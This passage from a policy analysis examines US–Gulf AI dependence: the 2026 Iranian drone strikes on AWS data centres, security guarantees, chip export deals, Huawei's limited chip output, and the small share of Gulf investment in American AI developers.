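| Major Defense Partner status for the UAE, September 2024 | Closer military cooperation and arms trade | Nothing |
| US–UAE AI framework, May 2025 | Nothing, in published accounts | Access to chips |
| Trump's executive order on Qatar, October 2025 | The United States regards an armed attack on Qatar's territory or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own security | Nothing specific, though a data centre could count as critical infrastructure |
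| Agreements with Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | A strategic defence agreement | A separate AI partnership, signed on the same visit |
| BIS rule for the UAE, July 2026 | Easier exports of military equipment | Chips without a licence for approved entities |

Qatar has the strongest American security promise, an executive order that Trump issued after Israel bombed Doha in September 2025. The order provides for a military response to an attack on Qatar if necessary, but a later president could revoke it. Qatar probably got it more because it hosts a large American air base than because of AI.

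The oil bargain had no treaty either, so the lack of a written promise doesn't settle the question. Carter made his pledge to defend the Gulf in a speech, and people came to believe it because his successors sent ships and troops. No president has publicly made such a pledge about data centres. The San Francisco Declaration comes closest, since it covers critical infrastructure, but its signatories agreed to it in November 2026, more than eight months after the first strikes.

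### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (2026). Banks, businesses and government bodies lost services.

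AWS divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power, so that customers can switch to another zone if one fails. The drones badly impaired two of the UAE's three zones. They interrupted 25 services and affected 34 more, according to heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones*. An attacker can target two zones on the same night, but accidents seldom disable two at once. Even if each zone independently had a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day, two would fail on the same day only about once in nine years.

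AWS advised customers to recover their systems in other regions, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. At the end of April it still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported. In September it stopped trying to recover the data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE's zones. Most customers had restored their systems elsewhere by then, according to Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

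The customers who lost most were those whose only copy of their data was in the damaged buildings. This is awkward for Gulf governments, which want data centres at home partly so that sensitive data never has to leave the country. Ukraine faced the same problem in 2022 and changed its law shortly before Russia's invasion to let ministries keep copies abroad.

Iran made clear that it might also attack other companies. Tasnim, a news agency with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published a list of about 30 sites linked to companies such as Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. Desmarais (2026) reported that some were in Tel Aviv, while *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf's AI Boom* (QOSHE, 2026), a Foreign Policy essay, counts 29 in Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE. On 31 March the Guards threatened 18 companies, including G42. They accused American technology companies of helping to find targets for assassination,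 according to *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (bne IntelliNews, 2026).

In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site, whose location was not public at the time. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war. The base's air defences may help protect the site, but being so close to the base also puts it in more danger.

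The Guards said they hit Amazon because it supported the American military. RUSI thinks Iran probably didn't know whether any military was using the buildings it hit, and suggests other motives, such as frightening investors and disrupting daily life. An army may lawfully attack a military data centre but not a purely civilian one, and an outsider can seldom tell them apart, because cloud companies do not publish where each customer's work runs. Emirati officials are considering putting military data inside mountains. This would protect the data and make it harder for an attacker to justify striking the country's ordinary data centres.

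### Lost oil and lost computing

The war disrupted energy supplies far more widely. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, which normally carries about a fifth of the oil the world consumes and about a fifth of the trade in liquefied natural gas. Before the war, the US Energy Information Administration estimated that spare pipeline capacity could carry only about 2.6 million of the 20 million barrels of oil that passed through the strait each day. Most of the gas comes from Qatar, whose tankers have no other way out.

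By June the International Energy Agency (IEA) had sharply cut its forecast of oil demand (Schuler, *Hormuz Crisis Leaves Lasting Mark on Oil Markets as Demand Slumps*, 2026). Markets had started to recover by July, but renewed fighting disrupted Gulf exports and ran down stocks again, gCaptain reported in August (*IEA Warns Oil Market Risks Mount as Hormuz Disruptions Drain Inventories*, 2026). In November the IEA was still warning of higher costs for consumers and, in some cases, shortages. It called the crisis an unprecedented threat to energy security (EconoTimes, *Hormuz Crisis Becomes the Biggest Threat to Energy Security, IEA Says*, 2026).

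A driver in Ohio pays more for petrol when tankers can't leave the Gulf, even if the petrol came from Texas. The same driver would not have noticed the strikes on Amazon, because only six of AWS's roughly 120 availability zones were in the UAE and Bahrain at the end of 2025. AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a record annual rate of $169 billion, although much of its Gulf business was still out of action. Customers who moved to Frankfurt or Mumbai added to demand there, but the increase was small compared with the whole market.

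American presidents protected Gulf oil because a stoppage would hurt American voters. Losing a data centre mainly harms the people and companies that use it, many of them in the Gulf. This difference weakens the case that computing will bind Washington to the Gulf as oil did. Losing a large campus would be more serious, but even if every plan succeeds, the Gulf would have less than a tenth of the world's large-scale AI capacity in 2030.

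In a war like this, computing has one advantage over oil, because a blockade that stops tankers doesn't stop data. Several of the UAE's undersea cables come ashore at Fujairah, outside the strait, so the country could burn gas at home to run data centers and sell the computing abroad while its tankers were stuck. In a CNN report carried by KTVZ, one expert suggested that the closure might push Gulf governments to "go even faster into AI". But cables are vulnerable too. In September 2025, damage to several in the Red Sea slowed Microsoft's cloud traffic through the Middle East.

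### Chips as a reward for military help

Gulf states have long helped in American wars as part of the oil bargain. Saudi Arabia hosted much of the coalition that freed Kuwait in 1991, and Gulf states paid about $36 billion of the war's $61 billion cost. Washington has usually rewarded such help with weapons and protection, and in 2026 it also used access to chips.

When BIS raised the UAE's export status on 10 July, it cited the country's "support in advancing U.S. national security interests, including Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the campaign against Iran. BIS wrote in the rule that the UAE had "played a key role", but did not describe that role.

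The official wording links the war more closely to military goods than to chips. Taken literally, it means that the UAE earned the military goods by helping in the war and the chips by investing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives the military partnership as the reason for the UAE's higher status, which gives it easier access to military equipment. It then bases the chip exemption on the May 2025 framework and adds that the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to match its own AI investments with investments in the United States.

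But the 2025 deals can't explain everything. Saudi Arabia made its own AI deals that same week in May and pledged up to $1 trillion, yet Humain still needs licences. The UAE's part in the war may account for the difference, as may G42's agreement to let American officials monitor its chips, which Humain has not publicly matched. The administration already wanted to sell chips to the UAE, so the war probably sped up the concession more than it caused it.

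The UAE can offer this kind of help again, and it would be hard to replace. American companies can build data centres in Finland or India, but neither country can give the US Air Force a base 250 km from the Iranian coast. So the UAE's military position may have helped it get chips in 2026 more than its cheap power did. That position also brought the UAE under attack, because Iran fired at its Gulf neighbours for hosting American forces.

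### Would American ownership bring American protection?

During the Iran–Iraq war, Iran attacked ships trading with Kuwait, so Kuwait asked both the Soviet Union and the United States for help. In 1987 the Reagan administration let Kuwait register 11 of its tankers under the American flag so that the US Navy could escort them. That October an Iranian missile hit one of the 11, the *Sea Isle City*, and American warships retaliated by shelling Iranian oil platforms.

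G42 could do the equivalent of reflagging by selling a majority stake to American companies before its April 2027 deadline. An attack on its data centres would then be an attack on American property. Protecting them would be a much larger commitment, though, because a tanker needs an escort only in dangerous waters, while a campus needs air defences for as long as it operates.

American ownership did not deter Iran in March 2026. If the Guards' explanation is true, it helped to draw the attack. But the war cannot show whether Washington would fight to protect a data centre, because the United States was already bombing Iran when the drones hit Amazon's. An attack on a Gulf data centre while the two countries were at peace would be a better test. The 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities came in such a period, and the United States did not strike back.

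The Foreign Policy essay predicts that future AI deals will come with security guarantees and closer defence cooperation, because "protection is becoming inseparable from access". So far the UAE seems to be arranging much of the protection itself. Three sources told Reuters that the redesign of its AI project includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. In March the US government also told Congress it planned to sell the UAE 400 air-to-air missiles and related equipment for $1.22 billion, according to PRIA (2026), a service that tracks federal rules.

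That works out at about $3 million a missile. Analysts usually put the cost of a Shahed at between $20,000 and $50,000, so each missile would cost roughly 60 to 150 times as much as the drone it shot down. Jammers and guns are cheaper, but somebody still has to buy and operate them. RUSI asks whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-owned data centres, and what the owners should contribute. The published terms of the Gulf deals don't settle either question.

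### Where companies have invested since the war

If American companies left the Gulf, Washington would have less to defend there and the Gulf would have less to bargain with. In March DIGITIMES judged that exposing AI infrastructure to the region's conflicts was "likely untenable" for the technology giants. Two months later, *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* (Soliman, 2026) took the opposite view. It argued that Iran had meant to make investors hesitate and had failed, because the reasons for building in the Gulf had not changed.

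Most of what companies have said since then supports Soliman, though some of them had little to lose:

| Who? | Statements and decisions since the strikes | What another strike could cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Is replacing its damaged infrastructure | Its own buildings and machines |
| Microsoft | Declined to tell CNN whether the war had affected its plans | Its own chips in the UAE |
| Nvidia | Said in October that its plans "have not changed"; agreed a new project with Humain | Future orders |
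| OpenAI | Reported "good progress" in the UAE in September | Computing that it rents |
| G42 and the UAE government | Continued with the first phase; may spread out and fortify the rest | Probably the buildings and chips at Stargate UAE |

Ruth Berry's assurance on behalf of Nvidia in Combs (2026), *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, is weak evidence about the danger, because Nvidia is paid for the chips whether or not a drone later destroys them, and might also sell the replacements. In May one of Nvidia's regional executives told The National (*UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, 2026) that the conflict had made customers more eager for AI systems under their own control. He may well be right, but he has an interest in saying so because he sells the equipment.

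Amazon's behaviour is more informative because it lost its own property. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, told CNN during the war that he was as optimistic as ever about the region as a long-term investment. In September AWS confirmed that it was working to replace what it had lost and promised an update in the coming months. It did not say how much it would rebuild, or whether it would use the same sites.

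A chance of about 9 per cent over twelve years, or 0.8 per cent a year, of a strike completely destroying a data centre in the UAE would be enough to cancel its financial advantage over one in the United States. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, that advantage was about $350 million over twelve years for a 100 MW data centre, before counting the war. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Stargate UAE's cost, 100 MW of buildings and equipment would be worth about $3.8 billion.

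This figure is rough. Few strikes would destroy a whole site, and chips lose value as they age, so the owner could tolerate a somewhat higher risk. Lost business would lower the risk the owner could tolerate. For comparison, Amazon had run its Bahrain region for less than seven years, and its UAE region for less than four, when the drones hit. Nobody can estimate the risk from one war, but an owner would have to believe that another is unlikely or that air defences would stop most of the drones.

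A tenant such as OpenAI has less money at risk. If G42 owns the chips and buildings at Stargate UAE, the UAE is protecting an American company from the financial risk of building near Iran. This helps explain why OpenAI might stay, but it also means Washington would have less American property to defend on the site.

The war does not seem to have delayed the campus's first 200 MW, due in 2026, by much. It could affect the remaining 4 GW more, because companies have yet to commit most of the money and American operators are supposed to own most of the chips. Spreading that capacity across the country would limit the damage from any one attack, but each site would need its own air defences, power and cooling. Officials are also considering blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings. Building inside mountains could put data centres closer to Iran, since some of the UAE's mountains are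 in Ras Al Khaimah, which is closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is.

The length of the conflict may matter more than physical protection. The Gulf specialist Sons told the German broadcaster DW in June that the UAE had recovered from earlier crises and would suffer significant damage only if the conflict lasted a long time and the country could not adapt. According to Al-Monitor's *What Nvidia fallout means for Middle East tech plans*, the Guards said in mid-November, more than eight months after the war began, that they had targeted an American radar in Bahrain. Shipping through Hormuz had still not returned to normal by then.

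## Whether each side can replace the other: Chinese chips and other capital

In the earlier example, the second mill freed the baker from depending on the first even before she bought flour from it. For Gulf buyers of AI chips, the alternative supplier would have to be Chinese. Humain also buys from AMD and works with Qualcomm, which protects it against trouble at Nvidia, but both companies are American and so don't protect it against action by the US government. If Gulf money stopped, American AI companies would need other investors.

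### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the telecoms company that leads China's AI chip industry, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. The Ascends are so much weaker that together they will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's chips. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

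The gap is much smaller in memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read its memory. In the comparison below, a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (4-bit arithmetic) | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
| Rough price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Peak speed per $1,000 | 0.10 petaflops | 0.34 petaflops |
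| Memory bandwidth per $1,000 | 0.2 terabytes a second | 0.2 terabytes a second |

Generating an answer requires constant reads from memory, so on these figures the Ascend could be decent value for running trained models. But Epoch AI assumed the Huawei price. *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent. If $20,000 was the old price, the chip now costs $32,000 and no longer ties on bandwidth per dollar.

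Memory also limits how many chips Huawei can make. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. American export controls have cut China off from the latest products of the Korean and American companies that make most of this memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the controls tightened in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, compete for the same memory.

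Other estimates are similar. Even with very generous assumptions about Huawei's production, the Council on Foreign Relations put the company's computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 1 to 2 per cent of American output. He was arguing for tighter export controls, but his case would be much the same with the higher figure.

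All these forecasts are uncertain because Huawei's output could rise quickly if Chinese companies learned to make enough memory. According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they devoted all their advanced capacity to them, but a shortage of memory limits production.

For now, Huawei would struggle to fill even a modest Gulf order. Matching the 35,000 GB300s that G42 had permission to buy in November 2025 would take about 236,000 Ascend 950s, nearly a sixth of Huawei's likely output this year. Matching a fully built Stargate UAE, with roughly 320,000 Nvidia chips, would take 2.2 million Ascend 950s.

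Chinese customers are also waiting for the same chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue this year, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

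### Offers without orders

In 2025 Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia a couple of thousand chips of its second-best model, because it was making too few of its best. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, reported in late August that nobody had yet confirmed a completed sale of Huawei's Ascend chips abroad.

Emirati organisations had shown no interest in the 2025 offer, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The Saudis seemed more open, and one person described talks with the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, as advanced. Three months later, in an interview published by The Japan Times (2025), Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he had guaranteed to American officials that his company would not buy Huawei equipment: "I will never do that." His promise covers Humain but not the rest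 of the Saudi state, so the agency could still buy Huawei's Ascend chips while Humain buys from Nvidia. Washington, which decides on Humain's licences, would probably object.

Egypt showed how a Chinese offer can help a buyer that doesn't accept it. In August 2026 Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government with 2,008 chips, which would have about the combined computing power of 300 of Nvidia's best. The State Department began putting together a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Soon after Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September, Egypt announced a 200 MW data centre with Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). The stated cost of $1 billion looks too low, since 200 MW would cost $7.6 billion at Stargate UAE's estimated cost per gigawatt. The $1 billion may cover only the buildings or a first phase.

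A Gulf government might get less from the same tactic. Washington already wants to sell it chips, and G42 and Humain have promised to stay away from Huawei.

Malaysia is a better test of whether a government would go through with such a purchase. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the country was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million, but had signed nothing. The US government had warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere in the world could break American export rules. If Washington enforced that warning, a Gulf buyer could not treat Huawei as a fallback, because buying Ascends could put its American supplies at risk.

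### The cost of switching

A company that moved from Nvidia to Huawei would have to adapt its software. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia's chips and use Chinese ones more for running the finished models.

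Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking very large numbers of them. It planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips by the end of 2026, whereas Nvidia's current racks hold 72. Such systems need more power and floor space, and they fail more often. The Gulf's cheap electricity would make the extra power easier to afford than in most places. But a campus with a fixed power supply would get less computing out of it, and the operator would have to refit buildings designed for Nvidia's racks.

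Losing its American tenants could hurt the UAE more than any of this. American companies are due to use most of the Abu Dhabi campus, and they would not move their models onto Huawei chips, so the UAE would have to find other customers for several gigawatts of slower machines.

### What free Chinese models change

Chinese developers have exported models much more successfully than chips, partly because many of the models are free to download. For example, Abu Dhabi's K2 Think is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Rasanah's *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States* also lists Saudi collaborations with DeepSeek and Zhipu.

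These models make the Gulf less dependent on OpenAI and other American developers. If an American company cut off a Saudi ministry's access to its model, the ministry could run a Chinese one on machines it already had. The Chinese developer could not take that model back, although it could stop publishing new ones. But free models do not make the Gulf less dependent on American chips. K2 Think runs on American hardware, and a popular free model gives people another reason to buy GPUs.

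Switching models is easier than switching chips, but it gets harder with use. A ministry that has trained Qwen on its own data and built it into public services would have to retrain and test a replacement. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that this difficulty is not unique to Chinese models, though leaving a Chinese partner could also cause political problems.

### G42 dropped Huawei and Saudi Arabia kept it

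In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases from Huawei, which had supplied servers and other data centre equipment (Fortune, 2023). Some Pentagon officials doubted, with some reason, that the break would be complete. According to Domino Theory, the Financial Times reported that G42 had given Huawei technology that American intelligence officials believed later helped extend the range of Chinese air-launched missiles.

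Saudi Arabia has made no such break. Its main telecoms company, STC, still uses Huawei equipment in its 5G network, and Huawei has put $400 million into a cloud region in Riyadh. A break would also cost the kingdom more, because STC would have to replace parts of a national network, whereas G42 had to replace equipment in its own data centres. In the United States, small carriers alone estimated that removing Huawei and ZTE equipment would cost about $5 billion.

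Huawei's 5G antennas cannot replace Nvidia's AI chips, but keeping Huawei in Saudi Arabia also keeps its engineers, offices and contracts there, which would save time if Huawei ever had enough AI chips to sell. Lee describes China's technology business in the region as broad but shallow. Chinese companies have signed dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, but the largest one with a published value is a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial recognition company.

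Saudi Arabia does not seem to have lost much by keeping Chinese suppliers as an option. In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave Humain and G42 the same allowance on the same day, although only G42 had cut its ties with Huawei. The UAE has had better terms since July 2026, but that may be due as much to the war as to its break with China.

### Would a buyers' cartel work?

Saudi Arabia and the UAE compete for the same companies. Since 2024 the Saudi government has generally refused contracts to foreign companies whose regional headquarters are outside the kingdom, a policy aimed largely at those based in Dubai. The two governments have also fallen out over oil and Yemen. In July 2021 the UAE held up an agreement among oil producers until it got a higher production quota. In December 2025 Saudi aircraft bombed what Riyadh said was an Emirati weapons shipment at a Yemeni port.

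Even if they got on well, they would have less power as joint buyers of chips than they had as joint sellers of oil. OPEC's members pumped about half of the world's oil in 1973. The UAE's reported ceiling of 500,000 chips a year and Humain's plan for 600,000 over three years add up to 700,000 a year, or 12 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2026. Some of Humain's chips are for the United States, so the Gulf share would be lower. The 70,000 chips that Washington approved for the two companies in November 2025 are just over 1 per cent of that output.

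While chips are scarce, Nvidia would respond to a joint boycott by selling them to other buyers. In a glut, it would lose sales, so threatening to stop buying would give its customers some leverage.

The two governments could gain more by agreeing on what to concede. For instance, both could refuse to let American officials monitor their chips, though it is probably too late for that because G42 has already agreed to monitoring. They could also coordinate their investments, since their funds often invest in the same American companies.

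### How much Gulf money has reached American AI

When BIS eased export controls for the UAE in July 2026, it cited over $1 trillion of Emirati direct investment in the United States, Freifeld reported. Statisticians normally count an investment as direct only if the investor owns at least 10 per cent of the business, and American government figures using that definition have put the UAE's total in the tens of billions. The $1 trillion figure presumably includes the shares, bonds and property that Abu Dhabi's funds have bought over decades, very little of which relates to AI.

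The pledges are just as hard to measure. At an even pace, the UAE would have invested about $245 billion of its promised $1.4 trillion by December 2026, but the pledge also covers energy and industry, including an aluminium smelter in Oklahoma. Saudi Arabia's original $600 billion package included $80 billion of technology investment involving Google, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD and Uber. The White House said the companies would spend that money in both the United States and Saudi Arabia, so part of the "Saudi" pledge was American money.

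Completed investments in AI developers are a better guide, although the funds seldom publish their individual shares:

| Investor | Company | Date | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| An affiliate of Mubadala | Anthropic | March 2024 | About $500 million |
| MGX | OpenAI | October 2024 | An undisclosed part of $6.6 billion |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | September 2025 | An undisclosed part of $13 billion |
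| Humain, MGX and Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | January 2026 | $3 billion from Humain; the others' parts of the $20 billion undisclosed |
| MGX and Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | February 2026 | An undisclosed part of $30 billion |

The $500 million bought existing shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It went to FTX's creditors, and Anthropic received none of it.

The four funding rounds raised about $70 billion. Humain supplied 15 per cent of xAI's round. If Gulf investors supplied a fifth of the total, which is a guess, they invested about $14 billion. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend around $650 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects. The Gulf's $14 billion would be about 2 per cent of that.

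A broader measure gives a somewhat higher share. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* puts state-owned investors' spending on AI and digital infrastructure at $66 billion worldwide in 2025, of which Mubadala, the Kuwait Investment Authority and the Qatar Investment Authority supplied $22.9 billion. That is less than 6 per cent of the roughly $400 billion the four cloud companies spent that year. But the three funds' total includes promises as well as payments, and some of it went to other countries.

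Gulf money is therefore a small part of the American AI boom. It matters more to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which have relied heavily on selling shares, than to Microsoft, which can pay for data centres out of its profits. But these three developers also have other investors. In February 2026 Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised OpenAI a combined $110 billion, about eight times the guessed total of Gulf money in the four rounds.

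### Why a stake is a weak threat

A Gulf fund that already owns shares in an AI company has much the same problem as Washington with chips it has already delivered. The company has the money and has probably spent it. Selling the shares would transfer them to another owner without taking any money from the company.

Selling is also difficult. Shares in private companies have few buyers, and the company can often block a sale. A stock market listing would make selling easier, but a fund that sold a large stake quickly would push down the price it received. Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI now gives it even less influence, because SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and Humain's stake became a small holding in a much larger company.

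Saudi Arabia made a threat of this kind in 2016, when Congress was considering a bill to let families of September 11 victims sue the kingdom. According to the New York Times, Saudi officials warned that they might sell up to $750 billion of American assets if the bill passed. Congress passed it over President Barack Obama's veto, and no such sale followed. Saudi Arabia did reduce its holdings of Treasury bonds that year, but low oil prices had left it short of cash.

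The US government can freeze the shares in an emergency, as it froze Iranian assets in 1979. It can also force a foreign investor to sell on security grounds. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the Biden administration had made a Saudi Aramco fund sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian chip start-up backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

### Why the next funding round is a stronger one

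A fund can decline to invest again without losing anything it already owns, and no American law can force it to invest. But the company may have planned its spending around the money. If Gulf investors due to supply $4 billion of a $20 billion round had pulled out, the other investors would have had to put in 25 per cent more to raise the full amount.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this danger in a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025. He thought that more than $100 billion might be available in the Middle East and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. But he warned that the prospect of money in future rounds would give the investors "soft power" over the company. He proposed to take the money but refuse any conditions that investors asked for. Anthropic accepted a Qatari investment two months later.

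Gulf investors would also lose by staying away, because the most valuable AI companies outside China are American and a fund that boycotted them would miss their growth. The UAE has promised between $35 billion and $59 billion for data centres in France, and MGX owns part of Mistral, but Europe has no developer on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic. A Gulf fund would be more likely to ask for something small, such as an office in Abu Dhabi or a favourable word to officials in Washington, than to refuse to invest.

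### What tighter credit would do

In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said share prices still looked stretched on some measures after recent falls.

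The cloud companies could probably manage if lenders became nervous. An extra percentage point of interest on $300 billion is $3 billion a year, less than half a per cent of their planned capital spending. Developers that depend on outside investment would suffer more. Suppose a developer valued at $400 billion sells $10 billion of new shares. The buyers get 2.4 per cent of the company. If its value had halved, they would get 4.8 per cent and could also ask for board seats or other terms.

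This happened to American banks at the start of the last financial crisis. In November 2007 Citigroup needed money quickly, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority provided $7.5 billion in return for interest of 11 per cent a year and a commitment to take shares later. The fund got no seat on the board. It turned out to be a bad investment, because Citigroup's share price collapsed and the fund had to take the shares at many times their market value. Gulf money became more expensive in the crisis, but this didn't bring Abu Dhabi any obvious political influence.

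Gulf funds may also have less to spend this time. The war has disrupted the exports that finance them, above all in Qatar and Kuwait, which have no pipelines that bypass the Strait of Hormuz. Humain has itself been looking for outside investors. A fall in AI shares would also reduce the value of the stakes Gulf funds already hold. Tighter credit would make Gulf money more valuable only if the Gulf still had plenty when others were short.

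### Which way the money flows

In the oil trade, Gulf governments had both the oil that importers needed and the money importers had paid for it. In 1974, OPEC's members took in nearly $70 billion more than they spent abroad. Importing countries competed to sell them weapons, factories and bonds to get some of that money back, and the International Monetary Fund borrowed from oil exporters to lend to countries that could not afford the fuel they needed.

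Gulf governments have the money but not the chips, and each purchase leaves them less to invest. The computing equipment for a complete Stargate UAE would cost about $30 billion. If G42 buys it, the company will pay American suppliers more than twice as much for that one campus as Gulf investors may have put into the four funding rounds.

Humain invested $3 billion in xAI, which is due to use Humain's planned 500 MW data centre, so Humain would own part of its own customer. Both investments would benefit if demand for AI grew, but a collapse in demand would reduce the value of Humain's shares and might leave xAI unable to pay for the data centre. A Saudi official who bought Treasury bonds in 1974 took no such risk, because the US government would pay the interest whatever happened to the price of oil.

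### Which side could find a replacement sooner

American AI companies could replace Gulf money within months, because Gulf funds supply only a small part of what the industry spends. The companies would have to offer other investors better terms or build a little more slowly.

The Gulf would need years to replace American chips in a large campus. China is not yet the viable alternative that CSIS describes, at least for hardware. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese memory makers expand very quickly and Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in a year. A 5 GW campus full of GB300s would equal about 6 million H100s. To match that, Huawei would have to supply the UAE with a third to a half of its annual output, while Chinese companies would still want most of it.

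Smaller users could replace American chips more easily. Huawei told Egypt that it could build its data centres in 12 months, and a Saudi agency that wanted a few thousand chips to run Qwen or DeepSeek could perhaps get them about as quickly. Washington's threat to withhold chips is therefore weaker against ministries with modest needs than against G42 and Humain, which want to sell computing power worldwide.

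A breakthrough in Chinese memory chips would strengthen the Gulf's bargaining position, but new factories take years to build, so Washington would have warning. A collapse in the AI boom could shift bargaining power to the Gulf much faster. Other investors would hold back, so AI developers would urgently need Gulf money, and Nvidia would have unsold chips and a strong reason to lobby against blocking sales to any customer. But the Gulf would gain most of this leverage while the chips and the developers' shares were losing value.
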